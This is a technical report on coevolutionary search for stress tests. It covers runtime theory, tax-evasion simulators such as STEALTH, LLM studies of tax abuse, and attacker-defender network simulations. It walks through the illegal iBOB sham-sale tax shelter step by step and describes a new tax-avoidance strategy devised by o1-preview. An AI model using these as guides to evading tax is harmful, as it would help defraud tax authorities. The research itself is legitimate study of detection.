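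The proof for coevolution tracks the gap between the number of ones in the design and in the test. As long as the gap is smaller than roughly ln λ / ln ln λ, at least one of the λ copies very probably overtakes the opponent. Usually several do, most of them by a small margin, so picking one at random rarely creates a wide gap. The total number of ones then grows by at least a half per generation on average. The pair has to gain about (2 − δ)n ones, which therefore takes at most 2(2 − δ)n generations on average. If the gap becomes too wide, all the copies score the same and the strings change at random, which is the simplest form of disengagement. The restarts are needed to recover from such runs.

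Taking turns is not enough by itself. Lehre and Lin prove in *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-Evolutionary Algorithms* that two simpler coevolutionary algorithms, which hold a single pair and try one new candidate at a time, fail to solve DIAGONAL in polynomial time. A third algorithm, PDCoEA, succeeds with high probability if its populations are large and its mutation rate is low.

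### The BILINEAR game

PDCoEA comes from an earlier line of work on a game with graded scores. Lehre (2024), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, defines the game as

BILINEAR(x, y) = |y|(|x| − βn) − αn|x|

where α and β are constants between 0 and 1. The design tries to raise the score and the test tries to lower it. The two are in balance when the design has βn ones and the test αn.

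PDCoEA keeps λ designs and λ tests. To produce a new pair, it draws two pairs at random, selects the first if it dominates the second and otherwise selects the second, then mutates the selected pair. The first pair dominates if its design does at least as well against the second pair's test as against its own, and at least as well against its own test as the second pair's design would. Dominance can be circular. Lehre gives an example of four pairs in which each dominates the next and the last dominates the first.

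Lehre nevertheless proves that PDCoEA gets close to the balance point in polynomial time, though only for a small part of the parameter range. α must exceed the tolerated error by at least 0.8, β must be smaller than that error, and each population needs at least 2,000 ln n members. The mutation rate χ must be below about 0.012, so that fewer than one copy in eighty changes. Lehre attributes the restrictions on α and β to the analysis, and reports that in experiments the algorithm, when suitably tuned, found the exact balance point for all values of both.

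When χ is above ln 2 (about 0.69), PDCoEA provably needs exponential time, with overwhelming probability, on BILINEAR and any other problem whose solutions are not too numerous. The algorithm selects any one candidate fewer than two times per generation on average, and each copy escapes mutation with probability about e^(−χ). Above ln 2, a good candidate therefore leaves less than one intact copy on average, so the population loses good candidates faster than selection replaces them. The theorems do not cover values of χ between 0.012 and 0.69.

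The scoring rule can also determine whether coevolution is efficient. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2023), in *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs*, analysed the (1, λ)-CoEA on a version of BILINEAR. The algorithm was efficient when a candidate's fitness was its worst result against the opponents, but inefficient when fitness was the average result, as in the pseudocode at the start of this report.

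### When the design is fixed

All of these theorems concern the search for a good design and a hard test together. The one-population algorithm in the DIAGONAL theorem changes both the design and the test and rewards pairs in which the test is easy, so it is not one-sided search. Its failure therefore proves nothing directly about a search for tests that defeat a fixed policy P. When P is fixed, the search only has to find the test, which is an ordinary one-population problem.

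On DIAGONAL, however, the ordinary problem is also hard. Let n be 100 and let P be a design with 90 ones, so that a test defeats it only if it has at least 91. About one string in 6 × 10^17 has that many. In a one-sided search that starts from a random test, every candidate gets the same score until the first success, so selection has no effect and each candidate is no more likely to succeed than a random string. After a billion evaluations, the chance of having found a failure is at most one in 600 million.

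Coevolution with replay avoids this. If the tolerated error is 0.1, the positive theorem guarantees that coevolution eventually produces a pair with fewer than ten zeros in total, so the test has at least 91 ones and defeats P. Because there were weaker designs to defeat first, each test had to be only slightly harder than the last.

This advantage does not depend on a weakness of genetic algorithms. Suppose the hardest test is a hidden string instead of all ones, and the best design is another hidden string, so the tester cannot simply write them down. Any method that runs tests only on P still has to find one of the rare strings blindly. Lehre and Lin prove in *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation* that a method that can also choose the designs needs only a number of evaluations proportional to n. The tester first finds a design that only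 just passes a test. If the tester then flips one bit of the test, the design fails exactly when the flip makes the test harder, so the tester can work out the hardest test bit by bit.

Coevolution succeeds here because of the other designs, and it is one way of choosing them. A tester who knows how to weaken P could instead make a series of weaker copies and attack them from weakest to strongest. If the simulator reported how close each test came to defeating P, one-sided search could climb that score without any other designs.

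The path also leads to P only because DIAGONAL places every design and test on one scale. A test that defeats a strong design also defeats all weaker ones, so the two meanings of "stronger" coincide. Defender R in the six-attack example showed what can happen when the two meanings differ.

BILINEAR shows the same danger in a case simple enough to calculate. With n = 100, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, a test y does 900 − 5|y| damage to a design P with 10 ones, where damage is the score with its sign reversed. One-sided search can improve steadily, since each one it removes from the test adds 5 to the damage, up to 900 for the all-zeros test. The balance point that coevolution searches for has a test with 90 ones, which does only 450 damage to P, less than the roughly 650 done by a random test with about 50 ones.

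The balanced test does 450 damage to every design, whereas the all-zeros test does 900 to P but only 270 to a design with three ones. If coevolution reaches its goal here, it finds a test that does equal damage to every design, while one-sided search finds the test that does the most damage to P. A tester who kept earlier tests might still have one that does more than 450 damage to P, because in Lehre's account the tests lose ones before they gain them.

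### No free lunch

For ordinary search, no method is better in general. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems, assuming that none evaluates the same candidate twice. Any advantage an algorithm has on one class of problems is offset by its performance on the rest.

Coevolution is a partial exception. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, consider a search that must pick a champion, which then meets its worst possible opponent. Suppose the search has tried every test on design A and found a lowest score of 4. If design B scores 3 on its first test, its worst score is at most 3, so B cannot beat A and needs no more tests. A search that skips the remaining tests of B does better on average over all problems than one that runs them. Service and Tauritz present another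 exception in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*.

The exception depends on what counts as a solution. Lehre and Lin's no-free-lunch theorem concerns the search for a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games where both players have the same finite number of strategies and there is exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. They count the distinct evaluations until the search first tries either player's equilibrium strategy. Every algorithm has the same expected count when averaged over any class of such games that stays the same when the strategies are relabelled. The theorem rules out a coevolutionary algorithm that is better at finding equilibria in general, but not one that does better by exploiting a known structure such as DIAGONAL's.

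A stress test can't use the shortcut for champions because it has no second design to compare with P. The original theorem applies to the search for attacks on P, but coevolution with replay also uses some of its matches on other defenders. If every possible table of damage is equally likely, those matches provide no information about P. Averaged over all tables, coevolution therefore finds a weaker worst case than one-sided search with the same budget. It can do better only on problems where damage to the other defenders helps predict damage to P.

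## Tax shelters and audit rules

Tax auditors deal with opponents who read the rules and change their methods when the rules change. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of BOSS (Bond and Options Sales Strategies), a tax shelter that promoters sold widely in the United States before the authorities disallowed it. Auditors changed their procedures to detect BOSS, but the new procedures missed a variant called Son of BOSS.

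*Computer Aided Tax Evasion Policy Analysis* (Rosen, Hemberg and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar case. After the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, issued a notice against a shelter called Distressed Asset Debt, a nearly identical scheme soon appeared that used trusts instead of partnerships. The history of Son of BOSS is not quite settled, since *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms* (Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2014) names a different predecessor, a technique called "shorting against the box". All three papers come from the same group at MIT and MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation.

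The group built a simulator called STEALTH (Simulating Tax Evasion and Law Through Heuristics). It evolves a population of tax schemes against a population of audit sheets, which are lists of suspicious events with a weight for each. An audit sheet that an agency has adopted is a fixed policy, and a scheme is an attack on it. Because the sheets list the same events and differ only in the weights, the damage a scheme does to one sheet may well help predict the damage it does to another. Coevolution needs this predictability to beat one-sided search.

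### A hotel sale without a taxable gain

When someone sells an asset, the taxable gain is the sale price minus the asset's basis, which is usually what the owner paid for it. Hemberg and colleagues give the example of 100 shares bought at $200 each with a $100 commission, for a basis of $20,100. If the owner sells them at $210 each and pays another $100 commission, the proceeds are $20,900 and the gain is $800. A higher basis means a smaller gain, so one family of tax shelters artificially raises the basis.

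Partnerships make this easier. A partnership files a tax return but pays no tax, and its gains and losses pass through to the partners in proportion to their shares. Each partner has an outside basis, which is the basis of their share, and an inside basis, which is their part of the basis of the partnership's assets. The two usually match, but when a partner sells a share, the buyer's outside basis is the purchase price, while the inside basis still reflects what the partnership originally paid for its assets. Section 754 of the tax code lets the partnership remove the mismatch by adjusting the buyer's inside basis. This is reasonable if the buyer is a stranger who paid full price, because the seller owes tax on the gain.

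In the iBOB (Installment Sale Bogus Optional Basis) scheme, a sham sale produces the same adjustment. Mr Jones owns 99 per cent of a partnership, JonesCo, which owns 99 per cent of another, NewCo. NewCo owns a hotel, bought for $120 and now worth $200. JonesCo's share of the hotel is worth $198 and has a basis of about $119, so selling the hotel directly would produce a taxable gain of $79. Mr Jones instead does the following.

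1. FamilyTrust, which he also controls, buys JonesCo's share of NewCo with a promissory note for $198.
2. NewCo uses Section 754 to raise FamilyTrust's inside basis in the hotel from $119 to $198.
3. FamilyTrust never pays the note, so JonesCo receives nothing and reports no gain.
4. NewCo sells the hotel to Mr Brown, an outsider, for $200. FamilyTrust's share of the price is $198 and its basis is $198, so its gain is zero.

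Each step can look lawful on its own, but the sequence is illegal because its only purpose is to avoid tax, and US law requires transactions to have economic substance. Rosen and colleagues compare such schemes to a trick for getting round a children's rule that a child in a queue may let a friend in ahead but not behind. The child lets the friend in ahead and then leaves the queue, and the friend lets the child back in ahead. The friend is now behind the child, although both obeyed the rule at every step.

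### From integers to transactions

STEALTH stores each scheme as a list of integers, which a grammar translates into transactions. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, the options are numbered from zero, and the program divides the next integer by the number of options and picks the option whose number equals the remainder. With the grammar that Hemberg and colleagues used for iBOB, the list 5, 8, 14, 7, 9, 22, 6 produces the sham sale.

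| Integer | Number of options | Remainder | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | One transaction, with no others before it |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | JonesCo gives |
| 14 | 5 | 4 | to FamilyTrust |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | a 99 per cent partnership share |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | in NewCo |
| 22 | 4 | 2 | in exchange for a promissory note |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | for $200 |

The grammar only has notes for $100, $200 and $300, so $200 stands in for $198. A complete iBOB scheme needs one more transaction, in which NewCo sells the hotel to Mr Brown for cash. The grammar has no symbol for the Section 754 election, which the simulator handles as part of its tax rules. For each transaction, the simulator checks that both parties own what they are giving and are allowed to exchange it. It then moves the assets, adjusts their basis and calculates the tax.

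Mutation replaces an integer at random. Changing 14 to 15 sends the partnership share to Mr Brown instead of FamilyTrust, which is a small change to the scheme. But changing 7 to 5 makes JonesCo give the hotel instead of a partnership share. The hotel involves no further choice, so the program uses the 9 to choose the other asset, and every later integer also determines a different choice than before. Similar lists can therefore produce very different schemes, which makes it harder for the search to improve a scheme gradually.

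### How a scheme scores

The weights on an audit sheet must sum to one, to represent an auditor's limited resources. If event i has weight w_i and occurs f_i times in a scheme, the scheme's audit score is

s = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + ... + w_n f_n

Hemberg and colleagues interpret s as the likelihood of an audit. This interpretation is loose because a heavily weighted event that occurs twice can push s above 1. A scheme with deductible loss d has fitness d(1 − s), and the audit sheet paired with it has fitness −d(1 − s), so one side's gain is the other's loss.

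The experiments use up to four events: an exchange of the hotel for a promissory note, a transaction between parties separated by one ownership link (such as Mr Jones and JonesCo), a transaction between parties separated by two (such as Mr Jones and NewCo), and the iBOB pattern itself.

The iBOB scheme removes a taxable gain of 79. Warner and colleagues also found a cruder scheme in their own runs that removes the same gain. In it, Mr Jones buys the hotel from NewCo with a note that he never pays, then sells the hotel to Mr Brown. This triggers two of the events on the audit sheet, the exchange of the hotel for a note and the transaction across two links. If the sheet puts equal weight on the three events other than iBOB and none on iBOB, the crude scheme has an audit score of 2/3 and a fitness of 79 × (1 − 2/3), or about 26. iBOB has a score of 0 and a fitness of 79. Both results depend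 on the sheet's weights.

| Audit sheet | Hotel for note | One link | Two links | iBOB | Fitness of crude scheme | Fitness of iBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, iBOB not listed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – | 26 | 79 |
| All weight on one link | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 79 | 79 |
| Adapted to the crude scheme | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | – | 0 | 79 |
| Equal weights, iBOB listed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 40 | 59 |

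### Three experiments

Hemberg and colleagues did 100 independent runs of each experiment. In each run, they evolved 100 schemes and 100 audit sheets for 100 generations, scoring each candidate against half of the opposing population.

In the first experiment, the audit sheets did not list iBOB, so the auditors could not detect it with any choice of weights. Even so, only 34 per cent of runs found it. In those runs, the schemes first settled on transactions that the auditors could detect, and iBOB became dominant only after the auditors increased the weights on those transactions. The weights then stopped changing, because no change could reduce iBOB's fitness.

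In most of the other runs, a suspicious scheme spread early, the auditors learned to detect it, and the schemes' fitness stayed close to its minimum. In the rest, suspicious schemes appeared one after another and the auditors caught each one. Hemberg and colleagues expect that most runs would reach iBOB with more generations, but they do not report any longer runs.

In the second experiment, the sheets also listed iBOB, and all four weights started at 0.25 on average. The schemes had minimal fitness throughout, and the weights hardly moved. But the formula gives iBOB a fitness of 59 against a sheet with four equal weights, so "minimal" probably doesn't mean zero. It may mean the lowest level the auditors can enforce. If each event has some scheme that triggers it alone, raising one weight exposes the sheet to another scheme, and equal weights give the smallest worst-case loss.

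To produce cycling in the third experiment, Hemberg and colleagues set the lowest weight on every sheet to zero, so that each sheet always had a blind spot. The schemes spread quickly into the most common blind spot, the auditors slowly shifted their weights to cover it, and another opened. Hemberg and colleagues regard the auditors' slower response as realistic, but STEALTH uses no data from real audits, so it resembles them only in the general pattern. The cycling could still be useful for a stress test, because the best schemes from the different phases would together exploit every blind spot.

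### Did the auditors need to move?

The first experiment illustrates how co-adaptation can help. If the auditors ignore the crude scheme, it removes just as much tax as iBOB, and the search has no reason to prefer the subtler scheme. Crude schemes are also easier to find, because many different openly fraudulent transactions avoid the tax. Auditors who adapt make these schemes unprofitable one after another, leaving the schemes they can't detect. Defender Q did the same in the six-attack example when it blocked attack 2.

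Warner and colleagues had already run a one-sided search with a very similar simulator. They evolved 5,000 schemes for 10 generations, 100 times in each of three conditions. With no audit, the great majority of runs that eliminated the tax used a crude scheme. When they penalised transactions between linked parties, substantially more runs produced iBOB. When they also penalised exchanges of the hotel for a note, the crude schemes almost disappeared and nearly 20 of the 100 runs produced iBOB.

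So a search against a fixed audit sheet can find iBOB, provided that the sheet already penalises the crude schemes. In that study, Warner and colleagues did the evolving auditors' job by hand. They looked at the schemes the search produced, identified the two tricks that most of them used, and penalised both. Coevolution automates this, although someone still has to write the list of events that the auditors can weight.

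The figures of 34 and nearly 20 do not compare the methods fairly. Each one-sided run generated about 50,000 schemes and scored each once. Each coevolving run generated only about 10,000 schemes but scored each against 50 audit sheets, for a total of about 500,000 scores, ten times as many as a one-sided run. Coevolution also had ten times as many generations in which to improve a scheme.

Hemberg and colleagues also ran a one-sided search, on a different network. They put two more partnerships between NewCo and the hotel, fixed the audit weights, and evolved 500 schemes for 100 generations in each of 100 runs. The search found an adapted version of iBOB, in which FamilyTrust buys the share of the partnership that directly owns the hotel. One passage suggests that this happened in all 100 runs, while the conclusion refers to a significant portion of them. Either way, the search succeeded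 without the auditors adapting. No run found a second version, in which FamilyTrust buys a share further up the chain, but that version does not reduce the tax, so selection would not favour it.

The order of events in the first experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems. Under equal weights, iBOB has a fitness of 79 and the crude scheme has 26. STEALTH selects parents by drawing two candidates and keeping the fitter, so reducing the crude scheme's fitness from 26 to 0 does not make iBOB any more likely to win against it. The auditors may have helped by reducing the crude scheme's share of the population before iBOB appeared. But iBOB may also take longer to find, in which case the auditors would have caught the crude schemes first whether or not this helped iBOB emerge. Repeating the experiment with the weights frozen would distinguish these explanations.

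Moving auditors are even less useful to a tester with a particular audit sheet P. If P ignores the crude scheme, that scheme already does 79 damage, and finding iBOB as well does not raise the worst case. If P penalises the crude scheme, the penalty already pushes a one-sided search against P towards other schemes, as moving auditors would. iBOB is "stronger" than the crude scheme in breadth, since it does 79 damage to every sheet that doesn't list it.

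### What it means to find nothing

In the first experiment, iBOB was available in every run and no auditor could detect it, yet 66 of the 100 runs failed to find it. Repeating the search makes a miss much less likely. If each independent run has a 34 per cent chance of finding a scheme, the chance that ten runs all miss it is about 1.6 per cent (0.66^10).

The estimate of 34 per cent comes from only 100 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 25 to 44 per cent. The chance that ten runs all miss iBOB would be between about 0.3 and 5 per cent. The estimate applies only to iBOB under these settings. If only one run in a hundred finds a scheme, ten runs would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and a tester who has found nothing does not know whether any undiscovered scheme is easy or hard to find.

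A tester can never find a scheme that the grammar cannot express, however many runs they make. The iBOB grammar has five parties and four kinds of asset: cash, the hotel, promissory notes and partnership shares. It has no bonds or options, so it could not have produced BOSS, the scheme Hemberg and colleagues use to introduce the problem. STEALTH also treats FamilyTrust as a partnership. A simulator that does not distinguish trusts from partnerships could not have predicted that the promoters of Distressed Asset Debt would switch from one to the other.

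Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that they restricted the grammar to help the search, and that their model of transactions, audits and tax law is very simplified. They plan to add loans, other kinds of deferred payment and transfers abroad. Each addition would let the model represent more schemes but make any particular scheme harder to find.

The grammar is small enough to search exhaustively for short schemes. There are five choices for each party and ten for each asset once the values are counted, so there are 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500 possible transactions, though many are nonsense, such as a partnership trading with itself. iBOB needs only two transactions, and there are 6.25 million schemes of that length. The 100 runs of the first experiment together generated about a million schemes, so an exhaustive search would take roughly six times as many simulations and be certain to find iBOB.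 There are 15.6 billion schemes of three transactions and 39 trillion of four, so a guided search becomes more useful for longer schemes.

A simulator can also produce schemes that would not work in reality. The crude scheme is profitable only because the program does not tax a promissory note when someone issues it, and because nobody objects when Mr Jones buys a hotel from his own partnership. Warner and colleagues were surprised at how many such schemes the search found. They penalised these schemes instead of forbidding them, partly because this was simpler to program and partly because it was closer to how audits work.

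### A known scheme and a built-in cast

Hemberg and colleagues' STEALTH found a scheme, iBOB, that was at least five years old, although they present the algorithm as able to anticipate tax evasion. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had explained iBOB in a short video, *Simplified Example of a Tax Evasion Scheme Using a Network* (2010). The video has the same Mr Jones, JonesCo, NewCo, Family Trust and Mr Brown, and the same hotel, bought for $120 and now worth $200. According to the narration, the IRS already knew well how such schemes worked.

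STEALTH started with all of these parties and assets and with the tax rule that iBOB exploits. It had to discover which parties should trade, what they should exchange and in what order. The 66 failed runs show that this is a real search problem, but it is much easier than noticing that Section 754 could be abused. Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Modeling Tax Evasion with Genetic Algorithms*, an early draft of the 2014 paper, that their immediate aim was to include only the rules needed to reproduce a known scheme such as Son of BOSS or iBOB. They left undiscovered schemes for later.

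Rediscovering a known scheme is a sensible first test, because a search that can't find iBOB when given all the pieces is unlikely to find anything new. The group's earlier simulator rediscovered two known schemes, Son of BOSS and iBOB, according to Badar's MIT thesis, *Simulating tax evasion using agent based modelling And evolutionary search* (2014).

Showing that STEALTH can predict schemes would require a different experiment. Researchers could encode the tax rules as they stood before some scheme appeared, without choosing the rules with that scheme in mind, and see whether the search finds it. Or they could ask tax lawyers to judge schemes that nobody on the team had expected. Hemberg and colleagues say that they eventually want to compare STEALTH's schemes with real tax returns and ask experts about them, but the 2016 paper does neither. Even the version of iBOB for longer chains was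 one they had thought of before running the search.

### Later work

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) extended the approach, again using a known scheme, the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020. They translated a selection of corporate and tax laws into code and searched for profitable ways for a multinational company to arrange its subsidiaries, but did not evolve any auditors. They then compared the most profitable plans with the rest to find legal provisions that the profitable ones used unusually often. Two provisions of Dutch law stood out, pointing to the Dutch part of the scheme. A list of suspect provisions may be more useful to a legislator than a single clever scheme.

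*Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, MIT, 2025) replaced both of STEALTH's populations with language models. One acts as a tax planner and proposes transactions, while the other acts as an auditor and writes patterns to detect them. The planner consistently found iBOB, along with variants that Bhattacharya describes as more effective than those previously known. The contest again oscillated between avoidance and detection. Finding iBOB is less impressive for a language model than for a genetic algorithm, because the scheme may have been in the model's training data. The variants are more interesting, although they still belong to the family of schemes that the experiment was designed around.

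Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, doubt that simulators such as STEALTH can scale, because translating even a few sections of tax law into code takes so much work. They instead tested two language models from 2024 on a dataset of 36 known strategies, giving them the text of the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but none of the steps. Each entry in the dataset took an expert at least nine hours to write and check. Each model wrote 36 strategies, and an expert judged 11 from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be fully workable.

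One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses an investment fund that holds two opposite bets, so that one loses as much as the other gains. The fund first sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns most of the fund, so most of the loss goes to the taxpayer. Other investors then put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning bet, and most of the gain goes to the other investors. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources and found no earlier description of the strategy. It is better evidence of prediction than anything from STEALTH, and finding it involved neither a genetic algorithm nor an adapting auditor. However, the prompt gave the model a starting point by including the law, situation and goal from a related known strategy.

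A search that works directly with the text of the law is not limited by a grammar, but it has no simulator to score each scheme. To test whether language models could replace the simulator, Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each of the 36 strategies so that none would work. Three newer models still rated 12 to 20 of these altered strategies as potentially viable. A search that selected schemes by such ratings would risk producing arguments that the model rates highly instead of schemes that would survive an audit.

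Tax authorities do not appear to have adopted STEALTH. MITRE's grants for the project ran from September 2012 to August 2015, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. An IRS spokesman declined to comment for *IRS Enlists Algorithms To Fight Tax Evasion* (Browning, 2015), a New York Times article about the research. Sanith Wijesinghe, one of the MITRE researchers, told Browning it was unclear whether other parts of the tax code could be coded as easily as the partnership rules.

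Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 strategies from the later work with IRS researchers. The IRS now uses AI for hundreds of purposes, some of which it has not yet assessed for risk, according to a report covered in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). These uses could include a tool like STEALTH, but no tax authority seems to have said publicly that it uses one.

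## Attackers and defenders in simulated computer networks

Unlike tax auditing, network security has simulators that many research groups share. One of them, CybORG, models computers, their users, intruders and defenders, and has been used in a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. Hemberg, who led the STEALTH work on tax, later used the fourth challenge, CAGE 4, to compare one-sided search with coevolution. At first, coevolution appears to do clearly worse.

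### Red and blue teams in CAGE 4

In the CAGE 4 story, a red nation tries to disrupt a server that supports a blue nation's mission. Five blue agents guard two deployed networks and a headquarters, but nobody guards a contractor's network. Red starts with access to one of the contractor's machines. Its agents can look for other machines, break into them, gain more control and disrupt services. Blue's agents can monitor and analyse activity, set up decoys, remove intruders, restore machines and block traffic.

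Simulated users try to work throughout. Whenever one can't, blue loses up to 10 points, depending on where this happens and the phase of the mission, and red gains the same number. The cause doesn't matter, so red also gains points if blue blocks its own users. Blue's best possible score is 0.

Entrants in the competition can train only blue teams. Hemberg and colleagues made the red team trainable too, and added a fixed blue team that picks actions at random with set probabilities for each situation.

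The experiments used four evolutionary algorithms. Two evolved a table of probabilities like the fixed team's. The other two evolved short programs made of if-statements, and one of those two used a language model to make the mutations. Each algorithm evolved red against the fixed blue team, blue against a fixed red team, and both sides together. When both sides evolved, every red team faced every blue team in every generation. The populations had 10 members, and each experiment had six trials of at least 20 generations.

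With all four algorithms, attackers and defenders both reached higher rewards under one-sided search than under coevolution, and held them better. Coevolution made the rewards fluctuate.

The blue half of this result provides little evidence about the algorithms. When blue evolved alone, at least one of the random starting blue teams already scored 0, so the best score could not improve. The fixed red team was evidently too weak to test a defence. The coevolving red teams were harder opponents, since one of the algorithms rarely produced a blue team that scored 0 against them. The red half is more interesting because red kept improving against the fixed blue team.

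### Scores against a moving opponent

Even so, the higher rewards do not show that one-sided search found stronger attacks. Red's reward in a one-sided run is the damage it does to the fixed blue team, while in a coevolving run it is the average damage to ten blue teams that selection has been improving.

Suppose a one-sided red team scores 80 against the fixed blue team, and a coevolved red team scores 50 against its current opponents. Against the fixed blue team, the coevolved attackers might score 100 if that team is weaker than their current opponents, or 20 if they have specialised in weaknesses it doesn't have. The published curves are compatible with either result. Hemberg and colleagues point out that the best coevolved team's reward can fall from one generation to the next even though the algorithm carries that team over unchanged.

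In *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity*, Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues (2023) give figures for how large this effect can be. They trained attackers and defenders together in CyberBattleSim, an open-source simulator, on a network of six machines. The agents were neural networks trained with reinforcement learning, evolution strategies (evolutionary methods for adjusting a set of numbers) or mixtures of the two. After 24 hours of training with each method, they played every attacker against every defender 100 times.

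The attacker trained by reinforcement learning earned an average of 422 against the defender it trained with, while an attacker trained by one of the mixtures earned only 250 against its own training partner. Nearly all of this gap came from the defenders, since the two attackers earned 422 and 410 against the first defender, and 255 and 250 against the second. Shashkov and colleagues call the reward against a coevolving defender "somewhat uninformative", and during training they tracked the attackers' progress on a network with no defender.

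How a study adds up its scores can mislead in the opposite direction. In *What Is Your MOVE*, Knezevic, Picek and colleagues (2020) built a simulator called MOVE, in which a strategy is a short list of percentages for dividing a side's budget among its possible actions. An attacker's fitness is the number of machines it breaks into. The researchers evolved populations of 30 for 150 generations and repeated each experiment 30 times on networks of three sizes.

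| Maximum number of machines | Attackers evolve, defence is static | Both sides evolve | Both sides evolve, per opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.23 | 12.70 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 4.23 | 38.73 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 6.10 | 53.50 | 1.78 |

Knezevic and colleagues observe that average scores are higher when both sides evolve, with attackers' scores increasing up to ninefold. However, an attacker's score in those runs is the sum of its results against all 30 defenders. After dividing by 30, as in the last column, the attackers score much lower than those in the static runs. Even the corrected figures don't compare the attacks fairly, because the two sets of attackers faced different defenders. It is also unclear which defences were used in the static runs, because one passage describes the single best of 30 random defences and another seems to describe all 30.

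### Replaying attackers on a frozen defender

Finding out which search produced the more damaging attacks in CAGE 4 would require running both sets of attackers against the same frozen blue team. Hemberg and colleagues did not do this, and they list the lack of any out-of-sample evaluation among their study's limitations.

Half of the experiment is already done, since the one-sided red teams were scored against the fixed blue team. The other half is to test the coevolved red teams against the same blue team. If the tester keeps the best red team from each generation, six trials of 20 generations produce 120 teams. Running each of them once would take only slightly more matches than a single generation of coevolution. The tester would then rerun the best teams from both searches many times, because each original score is based on only two runs per match and the highest scores are probably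 too high.

A fair test would also give both methods the same number of matches. Over 20 generations, each coevolution run uses 2,000 matches and each one-sided run uses 200, so all six one-sided trials together used fewer matches than one coevolving trial. One-sided search would need about ten independent runs for every run of coevolution.

O'Reilly and colleagues have built software that could do much of this work. Their network security framework, RIVALS, stores the results of every run, whichever algorithm produced them. It then selects some of the attacks and defences, plays every attack against every defence, and ranks them by several criteria. In one example, with attacks that overload parts of a network, they also scored the attackers on test sets that the search had not used. The attack with the best combined score did not have the best minimum score.

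Attackers' rankings can depend even more on which defender they face. Shashkov and colleagues held another tournament in SNAPT, a simpler game of their own with three machines and 20 moves for each side. The table shows how many games out of 100 three of their attackers won. Actor-critic is a form of reinforcement learning, cross-entropy and (1+1)-ES are evolution strategies, and AlphaZero learns by searching through possible future moves.

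| Attacker's training | Actor-critic defender | Cross-entropy defender | (1+1)-ES defender | Untrained defender | Average over six defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero with an evolution strategy | 100 | 30 | 29 | 49 | 68.0 |
| AlphaZero | 65 | 4 | 8 | 31 | 35.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 13 | 12 | 28 | 47 | 22.0 |

On average, the AlphaZero attacker is better than the cross-entropy attacker. But the cross-entropy attacker is a greater threat to the (1+1)-ES defender, which it beats 28 times, compared with 8 for the AlphaZero attacker. The actor-critic defender seems to have overspecialised, since it does far better than an untrained defender against the cross-entropy attacker but far worse against the other two attackers.

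These differences may not be typical of the methods, because Shashkov and colleagues trained only one attacker and one defender with each. The differences also almost disappeared when both sides could search ahead during the games. Neither tournament can show how coevolution compares with one-sided search, because every trained attacker had learned against a defender that was also learning.

Rush's (2015) master's thesis, *Cyber Security Research Frameworks For Coevolutionary Network Defense*, tested both evolution against a fixed opponent and coevolution. It describes a simulator called CANDLES, in which attackers try to steal data and defenders try to limit both the theft and their own costs. The first set of experiments covered all 16 combinations of weak or strong starting attackers, weak or strong starting defenders, and whether each side evolved. Each experiment had 30 runs of 100 generations.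 Rush considers an evolving attacker and a static defender the most realistic combination, because organisations usually install their defences once and rarely change them.

Rush measured progress by testing the best attacker from every generation against the best defender from every generation. This is a form of replay, and it largely avoids the problem that opponents change between generations. If later attackers do more damage than earlier ones to the same defender, they have improved against that defender, regardless of how their scores changed during evolution.

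In one experiment, weak attackers made no progress against a strong static defence because they never gained a foothold in the network. In a paired experiment, the strong defenders evolved as well. The attackers then improved, and the late attackers did best against the earliest defenders. This is weaker evidence than it appears that coevolution found a way past a defence that had defeated one-sided search.

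This is unlikely because the strong defence was designed to detect every intrusion and had a countermeasure that always worked, so there was probably no successful attack to find. The early defenders that the attackers learned to beat had most likely lost some of this protection through mutation or recombination. If so, the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that the original defence never had. Rush could have checked this by running those attackers against the original defence, but the thesis reports no such test.

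### Climbing without a population

In the second version of CANDLES, an attacker was now a decision tree that chose one action per turn. A defender could change the connections between 20 machines, harden some of the machines, and place intrusion prevention systems, which detect and block attacks, on some of the connections. Rush also added a much simpler search as a baseline. This was a hill climber that started with one random attacker and one random defender and kept any random mutation that improved either of them. It stopped after 100 mutations in a row improved neither side.

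In nearly every configuration, at least half of the climbs stopped after one or two rounds, although a few went on for hundreds or thousands. Rush infers that the fitness landscape is mostly flat, with scattered, jagged mountains, and that this justifies using coevolution. In the one exception, the attacker started from a random machine instead of the edge of the network, and the median climb lasted about 3,800 rounds.

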